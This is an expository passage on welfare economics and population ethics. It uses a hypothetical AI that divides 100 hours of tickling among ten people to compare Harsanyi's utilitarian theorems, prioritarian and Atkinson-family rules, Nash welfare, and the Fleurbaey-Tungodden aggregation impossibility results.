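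When μ is 1, the printed formula puts everyone's combined consumption into u, when it should use consumption per head. If ν is also 0, the number of people drops out of the score, so the formula can't produce the preference for a small population that Growiec and Prettner describe. Using consumption per head fixes this, and we can then apply the formula to the earlier example, in which the AI has 100 hours, each life uses one hour, and a person's happiness is the square root of what remains of their share.

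| Weight on population (ν) | Number of people the AI creates | Happiness of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the total) | 50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | about 33 | about 1.4 |
| 0.6 | about 17 | about 2.2 |
| 0.5 or less (including the average, at 0) | 1 | almost 10 |

Intermediate weights give intermediate populations only over part of the range. Between 0.6 and 0.5 the number of people falls from about 17 to one, so a small disagreement about ν could determine whether nearly everybody exists. Using a different curve instead of the square root would change where this drop happens.

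Adjusting the other number, μ, would not reproduce the tickling case, because the formula measures inequality in consumption and assumes that everyone benefits equally from the same amount. With ten people and μ = 1, every division of the hours gets the same score, and any lower value gives equal shares the highest score. To make Ana's conversion rate count, we would have to replace consumption in the formula with each person's happiness.

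Growiec and Prettner don't say which values an AI should have, but they point out that any values it has will differ from some people's, and may differ widely from the average person's. So even an AI whose goals match ours in principle could produce bad outcomes for many people.

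## Harsanyi's case for adding up well-being

Bentham held that we should add up everyone's pleasures and pains but, as Greaves points out, never explained why adding was the right way to combine them. Mill and Sidgwick also took it for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it in the 1950s, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think his argument may be the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. Harsanyi started from assumptions about risk that look much harder to deny than the claim that well-being should be added up. Anyone who objects to giving Ana all 100 hours therefore has to say where his argument goes wrong.

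### Choosing as if you could be anyone

If the AI asked the ten people how to divide the hours, each might reasonably answer "give them to me". Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, removed this bias by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. He sketched the idea in a few lines, and economists now call the result the impartial-observer theorem.

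Suppose an observer must choose a division before she learns which of the ten people she will be. She will take on that person's tastes as well as their place, so if she turns out to be Ana, she will be as ticklish as Ana. If Ana gets all the hours, the observer has a one in ten chance of 300 units and a nine in ten chance of nothing, so her expected happiness is 30 units. Under the equal split, she has a one in ten chance of 30 units and a nine in ten chance of 10, so her expected happiness is 12 units. If she wants to maximise her expected happiness, she gives everything to Ana.

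The observer's expected happiness is the average over the ten people, so it is highest under the division with the largest total. This makes the sum seem less strange, because we can imagine one person weighing up her chances instead of a crowd enjoying 300 units between them.

The argument works only if the observer respects each person's own point of view. When she imagines being Ben, she must rank his prospects by how good they are for Ben, even if she would hate to live as he does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk treat this as a separate premise, which Harsanyi didn't state clearly until later.

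John Rawls later used a similar device and reached a very different conclusion. His choosers have to follow maximin without using probabilities, so they would refuse to give everything to Ana because that would leave nine of the ten places with nothing.

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) rejects the whole approach. If Ben complains that he got no tickling, the AI could reply that he would have accepted the gamble if he hadn't known who he was. But he was never going to be Ana, and Parfit doubts that a person who bears a great burden for the sake of people much better off has to accept such an answer. He also thinks the argument's premises are too close to its conclusion. Utilitarianism is roughly self-interest plus impartiality, and the argument's chooser is self-interested and made impartial by not knowing who she is.

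### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a second argument that does without the observer. It uses expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Someone's ranking of prospects fits the theory if we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This is possible if the ranking satisfies four axioms:

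- **Completeness:** any two prospects can be compared.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both leaves the first mixture better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

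Suppose each person's ranking and the AI's moral ranking all satisfy these axioms, and the AI is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. According to the aggregation theorem, the AI must then score outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

None of these conditions mentions adding one person's utility to another's, so it is worth seeing where the addition comes from. Leave the other eight people out of it for a moment and consider two ways of using a coin:

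- On heads, Ana and Ben each get ten hours of tickling. On tails, neither gets any.
- On heads, only Ana gets ten hours. On tails, only Ben does.

Ana has a half chance of ten hours with either coin, so she is indifferent between them. So is Ben, and therefore so is the AI. Suppose the AI gives a score of zero to neither of them getting any tickling. The first coin is then worth half its score for "both", and the second is worth half its score for "only Ana" plus half its score for "only Ben". Since the coins are equally good, the score for "both" must equal the sum of the scores for "only Ana" and "only Ben".

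If Ana is indifferent between two prospects that affect only her, the AI must be indifferent too. Its score for her hours is therefore her utility multiplied by some weight. The same argument applies to Ben and the other eight people, so the AI's total score is a weighted sum of all ten people's utilities.

The condition about indifference allows the weights to be zero or negative. The weights must all be positive if we also require that a prospect is better whenever it is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else.

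Even then, the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and they could decide who gets the tickling. Suppose the utilities are our units of happiness, with constant returns. If the AI gives Ana a weight of a third and everyone else a weight of 1, every division of the hours gets the same score. If it lowers her weight to 0.3, she gets no hours. A person's choices between gambles don't fix the scale of their utilities, so we can't tell from those choices alone that equal weights are right.

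Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fill this gap by assuming impartiality, which means that an outcome stays just as good if two people swap their levels of well-being. Ana at 30 and Ben at 10 is then as good as Ana at 10 and Ben at 30, and the AI has to use the same utility curve for both. This requires comparing their levels of well-being, which sceptics such as Robbins thought impossible. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial person must act as if he had made such comparisons. He compared this to decisions under uncertainty, where a rational person with too little evidence still has to act as if he had given each hypothesis a probability.

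### Whether those utilities measure happiness

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that describe how people rank gambles. Those numbers may reflect caution about risk as well as how happy each outcome would make someone.

Suppose the impartial observer's utility is the square root of her happiness. She still prefers more happiness to less and obeys all four axioms, but she is wary of gambling. If Ana gets everything, the observer's expected utility is a tenth of √300, or about 1.73. Under the equal split, it is a tenth of √30 plus nine tenths of √10, or about 3.39, so she now prefers the equal split. She values a one in ten chance of being Ana with 100 hours the same as 3 units of happiness for certain, and the equal split the same as about 11.5.

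When each person's utility is the square root of their happiness, an AI that adds up utilities still follows Harsanyi's theorem exactly. But it is prioritarian about happiness, because the same gain in happiness adds more utility when it goes to someone who has little.

Harsanyi was impatient with this objection. Sen wanted to call the numbers in the formula something other than welfare, which Harsanyi dismissed as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests they were talking past each other. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity means something only if we can say how to measure it, while Sen was content to rely on introspection.

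Greaves sides with Harsanyi, for a different reason. Suppose a mover storing cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until he says whether "twice as big" refers to the package's width, face area or volume. Greaves thinks talk of amounts of well-being was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to settle what it meant.

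This may justify adding up well-being, but the sum no longer favours giving Ana all 100 hours of tickling. If we measure well-being by the cautious observer's gambles, her first ten hours are worth about 5.5 units and all 100 are worth only 17.3. Her returns now diminish, so the argument's fourth premise fails and the equal split has the larger total, at about 33.9 units.

A hedonist who measures pleasure on an independent scale can't settle the matter by definition. Edgeworth, for example, treated the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit. If Ana's 300 units are 300 of those increases, we still have to ask how much risk anyone should take to get them.

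Harsanyi's argument for the sum therefore needs another premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's Hypothesis. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected well-being. If so, Ana has no reason to prefer 150 units of well-being for certain to a coin toss between 300 and nothing, and if the prize rose to 301, she ought to take the toss. The philosopher John Broome says this seems implausible at first sight.

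Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend risk neutrality indirectly. Given impartiality and Harsanyi's other premises, the same attitude to risk must be right for everybody. They think that if we have to pick one attitude, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But everybody could instead be equally cautious, and a cautious person will deny that equal gains and losses deserve equal weight.

Harsanyi also endorsed a third argument, first published by Marcus Fleming in 1952, which doesn't involve gambles. It assumes that if an allocation affects only Ana and Ben, how the other eight people are doing doesn't affect whether it is an improvement. With a few technical assumptions, this also produces a sum. But a sum of square roots of happiness satisfies the assumption too, so the argument can't show that the AI should add up happiness itself.

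Harsanyi did establish a connection between risk and inequality. If his premises are true, the same curve determines how cautious to be on one person's behalf and how much to favour the worse off. Anyone who thinks that Ben should maximise his own expected happiness, but that the AI shouldn't maximise everyone's total happiness, has to reject one of the premises.

### Tossing a coin for a treat

The economist Peter Diamond rejected independence for moral rankings in 1967. Suppose the AI has one treat that it can't divide, and that Ben and Fay, two of the nine, would each get 1 unit from it. Giving it to Ben is as good as giving it to Fay. The AI could also toss a coin to decide. The expected total is 1 unit in each case, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the toss. But the toss seems fairer, because it gives both a chance.

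If Diamond is right, a gamble between two equally good outcomes can be better than either of them. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the value of a gamble has to lie between the values of its possible results.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that Diamond's description of the outcomes leaves out how the treat was allocated. Perhaps "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Ben gets the treat because the AI picked him", in which case Harsanyi's theory can accept that the toss is better. A hedonist can't easily say this, because if Fay never finds out how the AI decided, she is equally happy either way.

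But Diamond's view has an awkward consequence too. Suppose the coin lands in Ben's favour. The AI can now give him the treat or toss again, and the reasoning that made a toss better than simply giving it to him still seems to apply. To avoid tossing for ever, the AI has to take into account that Fay has already had her chance.

The impartial observer faces the same problem. She is equally likely to be Ben or Fay, so she has a half chance of getting the treat if the AI gives it to Ben, and also if the AI tosses a coin for it. Harsanyi's observer doesn't care whether her chance comes from the coin or from not knowing who she will be. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that this indifference means she must ignore fairness, along with people's different attitudes to risk.

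An AI designed to give everyone a fair chance could draw one of the ten names at random and give that person all 100 hours. Ben's expected happiness would be 10 units and Ana's 30, the same as under the equal split. The expected total would be 120 units, 180 fewer than if Ana were simply given all the hours.

People who care about equality may object to another step in Harsanyi's argument. In his proof, a coin toss that gives Ana and Ben either ten hours of tickling each or none is exactly as good as a toss that decides which one of them gets ten hours. Each person's prospects are the same under both, but the second toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing while the other is tickled. Somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself can therefore prefer the first.

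### When everyone expects to gain

Abandoning the simple sum also has a drawback. Suppose Ben and Fay can each have 4 units of happiness for certain, or the AI can toss a fair coin that gives them either 9 units each or nothing. Each would expect 4.5 units from the coin. If the AI instead adds up the square roots of people's final happiness, the certain option scores 2 + 2 = 4, while the coin gives an even chance of 3 + 3 = 6 or 0, which averages 3. So the AI chooses the certain 4 units, although both people would expect more happiness from the coin.

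Caring about inequality can't explain this choice, since Ben and Fay end up equally happy whatever happens. The square root was meant to give priority to the worse off, but it also makes the AI cautious on everyone's behalf.

Toby Ord gave a harsher example in 2015. One option gives two people 36 and 49 units for certain. The other is a coin flip that gives them either 4 each or 100 each, so each expects 52. The square roots add up to 13 for the first option and to 12 on average for the coin flip. The AI again refuses the coin flip, and this time the option it chooses is also less equal.

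A prioritarian could deny that the coin toss is better for Ben. If Ben should be cautious too, and his interests follow the same square-root curve, 4 units for certain are worth 2 to him and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. This removes the conflict, but it also removes much of the difference between this prioritarian and a utilitarian who measures well-being by gambles.

Parfit accepts that a prioritarian may sometimes have to do what is worse for everyone in expectation. In one of his examples, one of two men, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise whoever is worse off from 10 to 20, or whoever is better off from 80 to 91. The second act gives each man an expected gain of 5.5 instead of 5, but we know it will do nothing for the man at 10. Parfit argues that if we should help the worse-off man when we know who he is, we should also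 help him when we don't.

That seems convincing. In a second version, Tom and Ted are either both at 10 or both at 80, again with equal chances. Parfit still prefers the act that would help them if they were badly off, because people's claims are stronger the worse off they are. Parfit says the two cases are the same from Tom's point of view.

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarians overlook the fact that a person's chance of good luck can make up for that same person's bad luck. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that even if prioritarians do overlook this, it doesn't straightforwardly count against their view of how to distribute benefits between people.

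Parfit also stipulates that we can't ask Tom or Ted what they want, which makes his second case easier for him to argue. If Ben and Fay understood the odds and both asked the AI to toss the coin, it would be odd to refuse for the sake of whichever of them was worse off, because they would be equally well off and both would have chosen the risk.

Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, define the view as a ranking of outcomes, which can be extended to gambles in more than one way. The AI could take the square root of each person's expected happiness and add those up. Or it could use the economist Marc Fleurbaey's rule, which finds, for each possible outcome, the level of happiness that would be just as good if everybody had it, and then averages those levels over the possible outcomes. If one of two people has 9 units and the other has none, that level is 2.25, because the square roots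 add up to 3 in both cases.

| What the AI maximises | 4 each for certain | Coin: both get 9 or both get 0 | Coin: one gets 9, the other 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total happiness | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the square roots of expected happiness | 4 | about 4.24 | about 4.24 |
| Expected equal level that would be as good | 4 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

Fleurbaey's rule accepts the coin toss that Ben and Fay win or lose together, and it also gives the more equal answer in Ord's example. It rejects the toss that makes one of them happy at the other's expense, though both expect 4.5 units from that toss too. The value of Ben's gamble now depends on whether Fay shares his luck, which is awkward for prioritarians who say the strength of his claim doesn't depend on how she is doing.

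If everyone expects to gain more from one option than another, adding up the square roots of their expected happiness ranks that option higher. This method also ranks Diamond's toss, which scores about 1.41, above handing the treat to Ben, which scores 1. But it violates independence, and its scores don't depend on how people actually end up. It ranks drawing one name from the hat as high as giving everyone ten hours, although nine people get no tickling after the draw.

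## Which welfare functions block the result

An AI that adds up the square roots of people's happiness won't give Ana all 100 hours, even if her returns never diminish. The square root belongs to a family of welfare functions that runs from the plain sum to maximin, and Ana's share depends heavily on which one the AI uses. Korinek and Balwit point out that welfare functions appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise utility. They warn that a bad one will do harm even if the developers mean well.

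### Priority and equality

Parfit gave priority to the worse off because they are at a low level in absolute terms, not because other people are above them. He compared them to people at a high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a unit of happiness matters more for Ben at 10 than for Ana at 30, but it would matter just as much for Ben if Ana did not exist.

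An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself objects to the gap between them. This view faces what Parfit called the levelling-down objection. Suppose the AI has given everyone ten hours, and then destroys 6 hours and 40 minutes of Ana's. She falls from 30 units to 10 and nobody gains, but the egalitarian has to say that the outcome is now better in one way.

The egalitarian can reply that destroying the hours is still worse overall, because Ana's loss matters more than the gap did. Whether a particular rule gives this result depends on its weights. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, discuss a rule that multiplies the total by 1 − α and then subtracts α times the average gap between groups. Suppose α is 0.6 and the rule applies to Ana and Ben alone. With Ana at 30 and Ben at 10, the score is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 4. With both at 10, it is 0.4 × 20 = 8,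 so an AI following this rule would destroy the hours. It would keep them if α were less than a half.

Prioritarian welfare functions avoid the problem because extra happiness for anyone raises the score. Maximin ranks the outcomes with and without the destruction equally, since the worst-off person is at 10 in both. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person in each outcome, then the third, and so on, and it favours keeping Ana's hours.

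### The Atkinson family

The economist Anthony Atkinson gave his name to the standard way of setting how much priority the worse off get. A person with happiness u contributes

u^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε)

to the score, or the logarithm of u if ε = 1. The number ε is the inequality aversion. When it is 0, each person contributes u and the score is the plain sum. When it is 0.5, each contributes 2√u, which ranks outcomes as adding square roots does. When it is 2, each contributes −1/u, which rises towards zero as u grows. As ε increases without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) sets out the same formula under the name alpha fairness.

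A small gain to someone at happiness level u has weight u^(−ε). If Ana is three times as happy as Ben, a small gain to her counts about 0.58 times as much as the same gain to him when ε is 0.5, a third as much when ε is 1, and a ninth as much when ε is 2.

To find Ana's share with constant returns, let r be a person's conversion rate and h their hours, so that their happiness is rh. An extra hour gives them r units, each with a weight of (rh)^(−ε), so it raises the score by about r^(1−ε) × h^(−ε). The score is highest when this amount is the same for everyone. Rearranging, each person's hours must be proportional to

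r^((1−ε)/ε).

When ε is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and Ana gets three times as many hours as anyone else. When ε is 1, the exponent is 0, so her conversion rate makes no difference. Above 1 the exponent is negative, and she gets fewer hours than the others because she needs fewer to be as happy as they are.

The table gives the tenth person's share of the 100 hours at three conversion rates. The other nine people have a rate of 1 throughout.

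| Inequality aversion (ε) | Rate of 3 (Ana) | Rate of 1,000 | Rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plain sum) | 100 hours | 100 hours | nothing |
| 0.5 | 25 hours | 99 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 6.0 hours | 21 minutes | 53 hours |
| No limit (maximin) | 3.6 hours | 40 seconds | 92 hours |

In the original case, even ε = 0.5 gives the other nine people 8.3 hours each, but total happiness falls from 300 units to 150. It falls to 120 under Nash welfare and about 107 under maximin. Harsanyi's defenders point out that any ε above zero can also make the AI too cautious when it gambles on people's behalf.

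Square-root returns reduced Ana's share less, leaving her with 50 hours, compared with 25 here. Her happiness was then 3√h, so the square root applied to her hours but not to her advantage of 3. Here it applies to her happiness, which reduces the 3 to about 1.7. With both square-root returns and ε set to 0.5, she gets about 19 hours.

When ε is 1 or more, Ana gets no more than ten hours, as the relaxed version of Sen's Weak Equity Axiom requires. A smaller ε protects the other nine people only if Ana isn't too efficient. If her rate is 1,000 and ε is 0.5, she gets 99 hours and the others get about six minutes each. Raising ε to 0.9 reduces her share to 19 hours.

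High values of ε have the opposite problem, because they can give most of the hours to the person who enjoys them least. Suppose the tenth person is Gus, who can barely feel tickling and gets a hundredth of a unit of happiness from an hour. When ε is 2, he gets 53 hours, which give him about half a unit. Under maximin he gets 92 hours, and all ten people end up at about 0.92 units. An equal split would give Gus 0.1 units and the others 10 each. Compared with an equal split, maximin therefore lowers the other nine people's total happiness by about 82 units and raises Gus's by about 0.8. Barta notes that Nozick also thought maximin was vulnerable to utility monsters, if the worst-off people could make unlimited demands on everyone who contributes.

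Another approach, described for two people in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), follows maximin when the gap between them is smaller than some amount Δ, and the sum when the gap is larger. When the gap is smaller than Δ, the score is twice the lower person's happiness plus Δ, which avoids a sudden jump where the rule switches. *Operational Research* (2023) suggests that people may find Δ easier to interpret in practice than an inequality-aversion number.

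Suppose Ana and Ben have 20 hours to share. Giving Ana all of them scores 60. Giving her five and Ben fifteen makes each of them 15 units happy and scores 30 + Δ. So Ana gets everything unless Δ is at least 30. If she got 1,000 units of happiness from each hour, Δ would have to be nearly 20,000. A fixed Δ may be easy to understand, but it can fail when one person gets enough happiness from each hour.

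### Nash welfare and the choice of zero

Only Nash welfare gives the tenth person the same share in all three columns. It multiplies everyone's happiness together, which ranks outcomes in the same order as adding the logarithms. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) criticises the sum for ranking 101 units for one person and none for another above 50 units each. The product ranks the equal outcome higher, by 2,500 to 0.

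According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), if the AI moves from the Nash division to any other, people's percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. At the equal split, moving an hour from Ben to Ana takes 1 of his 10 units and adds 3 to her 30. He loses 10% and she gains 10%, so there is no reason to move it. If her rate were 1,000 units an hour, she would gain 1,000 on top of 10,000, which is still 10%.

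Nash welfare therefore doesn't require the AI to know how Ana's units compare with Ben's, so Robbins's doubts about comparing people's satisfaction don't affect it. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which *Operational Research* describes as a kind of normalised maximin. The rule gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With constant returns, Ana gets a tenth of 300 units and Ben gets a tenth of 100, or ten hours each.

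But the percentage an hour adds depends on what level of happiness we count as zero. So far, we have assumed that someone with no tickling has no happiness. Suppose instead that each of the ten also gets B units from the rest of life. Under Nash welfare, the last hour must add the same percentage to everyone's happiness, so 3/(B + 3a) = 1/(B + b), where Ana gets a hours and each other person gets b. This gives a = b + 2B/3. If B is 10, Ana gets 16 hours, and if B is 100, she gets 70. Once B reaches 150, she gets all 100.

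A life surely contains more happiness than 150 hours of Ben's tickling, so if the AI applies Nash welfare to people's whole lives, it gives Ana everything, just as it would if it maximised the plain sum. A stronger preference for the worse off may not change this. If B is 1,000, ε has to be above about 4.2 before anyone else gets any time.

A prioritarian might accept this if all ten people have good lives, because even with every hour Ana is only 30% happier than the others. But many people would still think Ben should get a turn. Priority for people with worse lives can't explain that, so they must be objecting to how the AI shares out this particular treat.

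In bargaining theory, people usually multiply the gains each party makes over what they would have without an agreement. This removes B from the calculation, but the result then depends on the starting point. Suppose Ana would keep 60 of the hours if the ten people couldn't agree, and nobody else would get any. Nash bargaining divides the remaining 40 equally, so she ends up with 64 hours and the others with 4 each. If she had no right to those 60 hours, the result is no fairer than the starting point.

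The product also fails to rank outcomes properly when someone's happiness is zero or negative. If one person gets no happiness from anything, the product is zero for every division of the hours, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. If two people are both at −50, the product is 2,500, and making both suffer more, at −60, raises it to 3,600. Someone using Nash welfare has to set the zero point low enough that nobody falls below it, and that choice affects who gets the hours.

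Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the product to the sum. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three groups, and to pick the "best compromise". One proposal, for example, would save two groups $101 each on a medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save all three groups $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. When the sum and the product pointed to different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the largest product.

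This is good evidence that people care about more than the size of the total, at least when someone asks them for a compromise. It is weaker evidence that they favour the product. If an earlier policy had already saved each group $100 and we counted that too, the unequal proposal would have the larger product instead, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. It seems unlikely that many participants would change their choice for that reason.

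### Whether a large enough gain can justify any loss

Nash welfare limits Ana to ten hours in the original case, whatever her conversion rate. But that limit doesn't show whether a large enough gain to her could justify terrible losses for everyone else.

Suppose each person has had ten hours and the AI discovers a procedure that would raise Ana's happiness far above its current 30 units but reduce each of the other nine from 10 units to 1. Under the plain sum, the AI carries it out if Ana ends up above 111 units. If ε is 0.5, the threshold is about 622. Under Nash welfare it is enormous but still finite, at 30 billion, because the procedure divides the product of the other nine people's happiness by a billion.

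If ε is 2, no increase in Ana's happiness can make up for reducing Ben's from 10 units to 7.5, even if nobody else loses anything. Ana contributes −1/30 to the score when her happiness is 30, and her contribution always stays below zero, so making her happier adds less than 1/30. Ben's loss lowers the score by exactly 1/30.

The same reasoning applies to any additive rule, meaning one that gives each person's happiness a value and adds up the values. If the value of one person's happiness has no upper limit, then for any finite loss in the other people's values, some level of happiness for Ana outweighs it. If there is an upper limit, her gain can't exceed the distance from her current value to that limit, so it can't make up for a larger loss. An additive rule can therefore rule out such trade-offs only by limiting how much one person's happiness can be worth.

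We could get this limit by assuming that happiness has a ceiling. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) proposes a family of objectives for an AI policymaker that ranks outcomes as Atkinson's does, but also includes rules that favour the better off. It assumes that everyone's utility lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, since nobody can be infinitely satisfied or dissatisfied. This stops anyone from gaining without limit, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a share. If the maximum is 1,000 units, the plain sum still gives Ana all 100 hours, because those hours bring her to only 300 units.

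Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, considers using a limit on value to stop a society from tormenting one person for everyone else's benefit, but notes that it makes large gains to well-off people almost worthless. If ε is 2, raising someone from 15 units to 30 adds more value than any improvement above 30, even one that makes them a million times happier. This applies to everyone, so once all ten people had reached 30, making them happier could add little more value.

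A limit on one person's value also doesn't limit the total value of many people's gains. Suppose ε is still 2 and each person in a crowd at 30 units would gain 1 unit if Ben fell from 10 units to 1. Each gain adds 1/930 to the score and Ben's loss subtracts 0.9, so the gains outweigh his loss once the crowd reaches 838 people.

### When most of the claimants are digital

Even with equal shares, humanity can get very little if digital minds greatly outnumber humans. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, and the AI uses Nash welfare to divide the world's energy among them. If each individual's happiness is proportional to the energy they receive, everyone gets the same amount, however much happiness they get from each unit. With a thousand digital minds for every human, humanity gets about 0.1% of the energy.

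Raising ε increases humanity's share if digital minds need less energy than humans to produce the same happiness. Suppose each digital mind turns energy into happiness 120 times as efficiently as a human, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. With ε = 2, humanity gets about 1.1% of the energy. Under maximin, which makes everyone equally happy, it gets about 10.7%, the most that any rule in the Atkinson family gives it.

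If the digital minds already exist and their happiness matters as much as ours, it isn't obvious that humans should get more than this. A small country is not entitled to half the world's energy. But whoever chose to create those minds reduced each human's share by 99.9% under Nash welfare. A rule for dividing resources among a given population doesn't determine whether the AI should allow their creation.

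### Two kinds of tyranny

Suppose an accident at a television station has trapped a man, who is receiving very painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who devised this example, thinks we should free him at once, no matter how many millions are watching. If he is right, no number of small annoyances can outweigh one person's agony.

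The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed how hard it is to build this idea into a ranking of outcomes. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), they ask whether tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Their result concerns six conditions:

- Transitivity: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes this too, but here the ranking may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.
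- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in A than in B, then A is better.
- Pigou–Dalton: transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't make things worse, as long as the total stays the same and the recipient doesn't overtake the giver.
- Replication invariance: if we replace each person in A and in B with the same number of people at that person's level, the ranking of A and B doesn't change.
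- Minimal non-aggregation: there are a poverty line, a higher affluence line, and two amounts, one larger than the other, such that giving a worst-off person at least the larger amount doesn't make things worse even if any number of the best-off people each lose up to the smaller amount. The recipient must still be the worst off and no higher than the poverty line, and the losers must start at or above the affluence line and remain the best off.
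- Minimal aggregation: for at least one size of population, and however well-being is distributed within it, a small enough loss to one person doesn't make things worse if everyone else gains enough.

No ranking satisfies all six. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the conflict with 500 people, of whom 100 are at 0 and 400 are at 200. Suppose that giving someone below 10 at least 2 more units is always an improvement if each of the best-off people, who are above 80, loses no more than 1.

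The AI raises one poor person from 0 to 3 and takes 1 unit from each of the 400 rich people. It repeats this for each of the 100 poor people, which leaves the poor all at 3 and the rich all at 100. Each step was an improvement, so the final outcome can't be worse than the starting one.

The 500 people form 100 identical groups of five. By replication invariance, one person at 3 and four at 100 can't be worse than one person at 0 and four at 200. But anyone who accepts even a little aggregation will probably judge the first distribution worse, because one person has only 3 units more while four people have half as much. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove a version of the result that needs neither weak Pareto nor Pigou–Dalton, so rejecting those two conditions is unlikely to solve the problem.

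The plain sum violates the non-aggregation condition, and so does every member of the Atkinson family with a finite ε. Making each rich person's loss smaller only means that more of these losses are needed to outweigh the poor person's gain. Maximin violates the aggregation condition because it rules out any loss to the worst-off person, however much everyone else would gain. Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that anyone who rejects the first kind of tyranny and accepts replication invariance must adopt maximin. Sakamoto adds that if the special protection applies only to people below a poverty line, a rule that gives absolute priority to getting people above the line can also be an option. That rule still violates the aggregation condition.

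### Giving up one of the conditions

One way to block the result is to reject replication invariance, as the geometric Gini rule does by weighting people by rank. The happiest person's well-being counts once, the second-happiest person's twice, the third's four times, and so on. Among ten people, the worst-off person's weight is 512, slightly more than the other nine weights combined. A gain to that person therefore outweighs a loss of the same size to each of the others, but large enough gains to the others can still outweigh a loss to that person.

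The drawback is that doubling the population can reverse the ranking. For two people, levels of 3 and 10 score 16, more than the 15 scored by levels of 5 and 5. If each person has a twin at the same level, the unequal outcome scores 66, less than the equal outcome's 75.

In the tickling case, the geometric Gini rule gives Ana 3.6 hours, as maximin does. But taking an hour in equal parts from the other nine lowers the score by about 114 points, and giving it to Ana raises the score by her conversion rate. If that rate is above about 114, she gets everything, so a rule can satisfy both the aggregation and non-aggregation conditions and still give everything to a utility monster.

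Rules of this type also have harsh results in large populations. Sakamoto considers a gentler version, in which the weights fall by about 1% from each rank to the next and apply to the square root of well-being. If a million people are all at 100, this rule rejects a change that would raise 999,000 of them to 300, lower one to 90 and leave the other 999 at 100.

Sakamoto prefers to make aggregation depend on the proportion of the population that gains. He proves that if gains to some fixed number of people are always enough to justify a small loss to one person, the conflict with non-aggregation returns even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton. If a fixed proportion of the population has to gain instead, aggregation and non-aggregation can be compatible. His example of a rule that satisfies both combines average well-being with an extra penalty for each person's shortfall below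 a poverty line, with weights that depend on population size.

Suppose we apply a rule of this form to the tickling case, with a poverty line of 5 units and weights of 0.2 on the shortfalls and 0.8 on the average. An hour for Ben adds 0.28 points until he reaches the line and 0.08 after that, while an hour for Ana adds 0.24 points once she is above it. The AI therefore gives the nine others five hours each and Ana the remaining 55. If her conversion rate were above 3.5, she would get all 100 hours. As Sakamoto acknowledges, the rule can also favour great suffering for one person if that makes a whole nation happier.

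Another option is to give up transitivity. On a model that Fleurbaey and colleagues trace to Thomas Nagel and Scanlon, we compare two outcomes by the strongest complaint anyone has in each. A person's complaint is what they lose by not getting the other outcome, with extra weight if they are badly off. We choose the outcome in which the strongest complaint is weaker, however many people have lesser complaints.

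If we measure complaints as differences between square roots, levels of 1, 1 and 15 for three people are better than 1, 0 and 17, because the second person's complaint about getting 0 instead of 1 is the strongest. Similarly, 1, 0 and 17 are better than 0, 0 and 25, because the first person's complaint is the strongest. But 0, 0 and 25 are better than 1, 1 and 15, because the third person's complaint about getting 15 instead of 25 is slightly stronger than either of the others' complaints about getting 0 instead of 1. If all three outcomes are available, each is worse than one of the others, so the AI has no best option.

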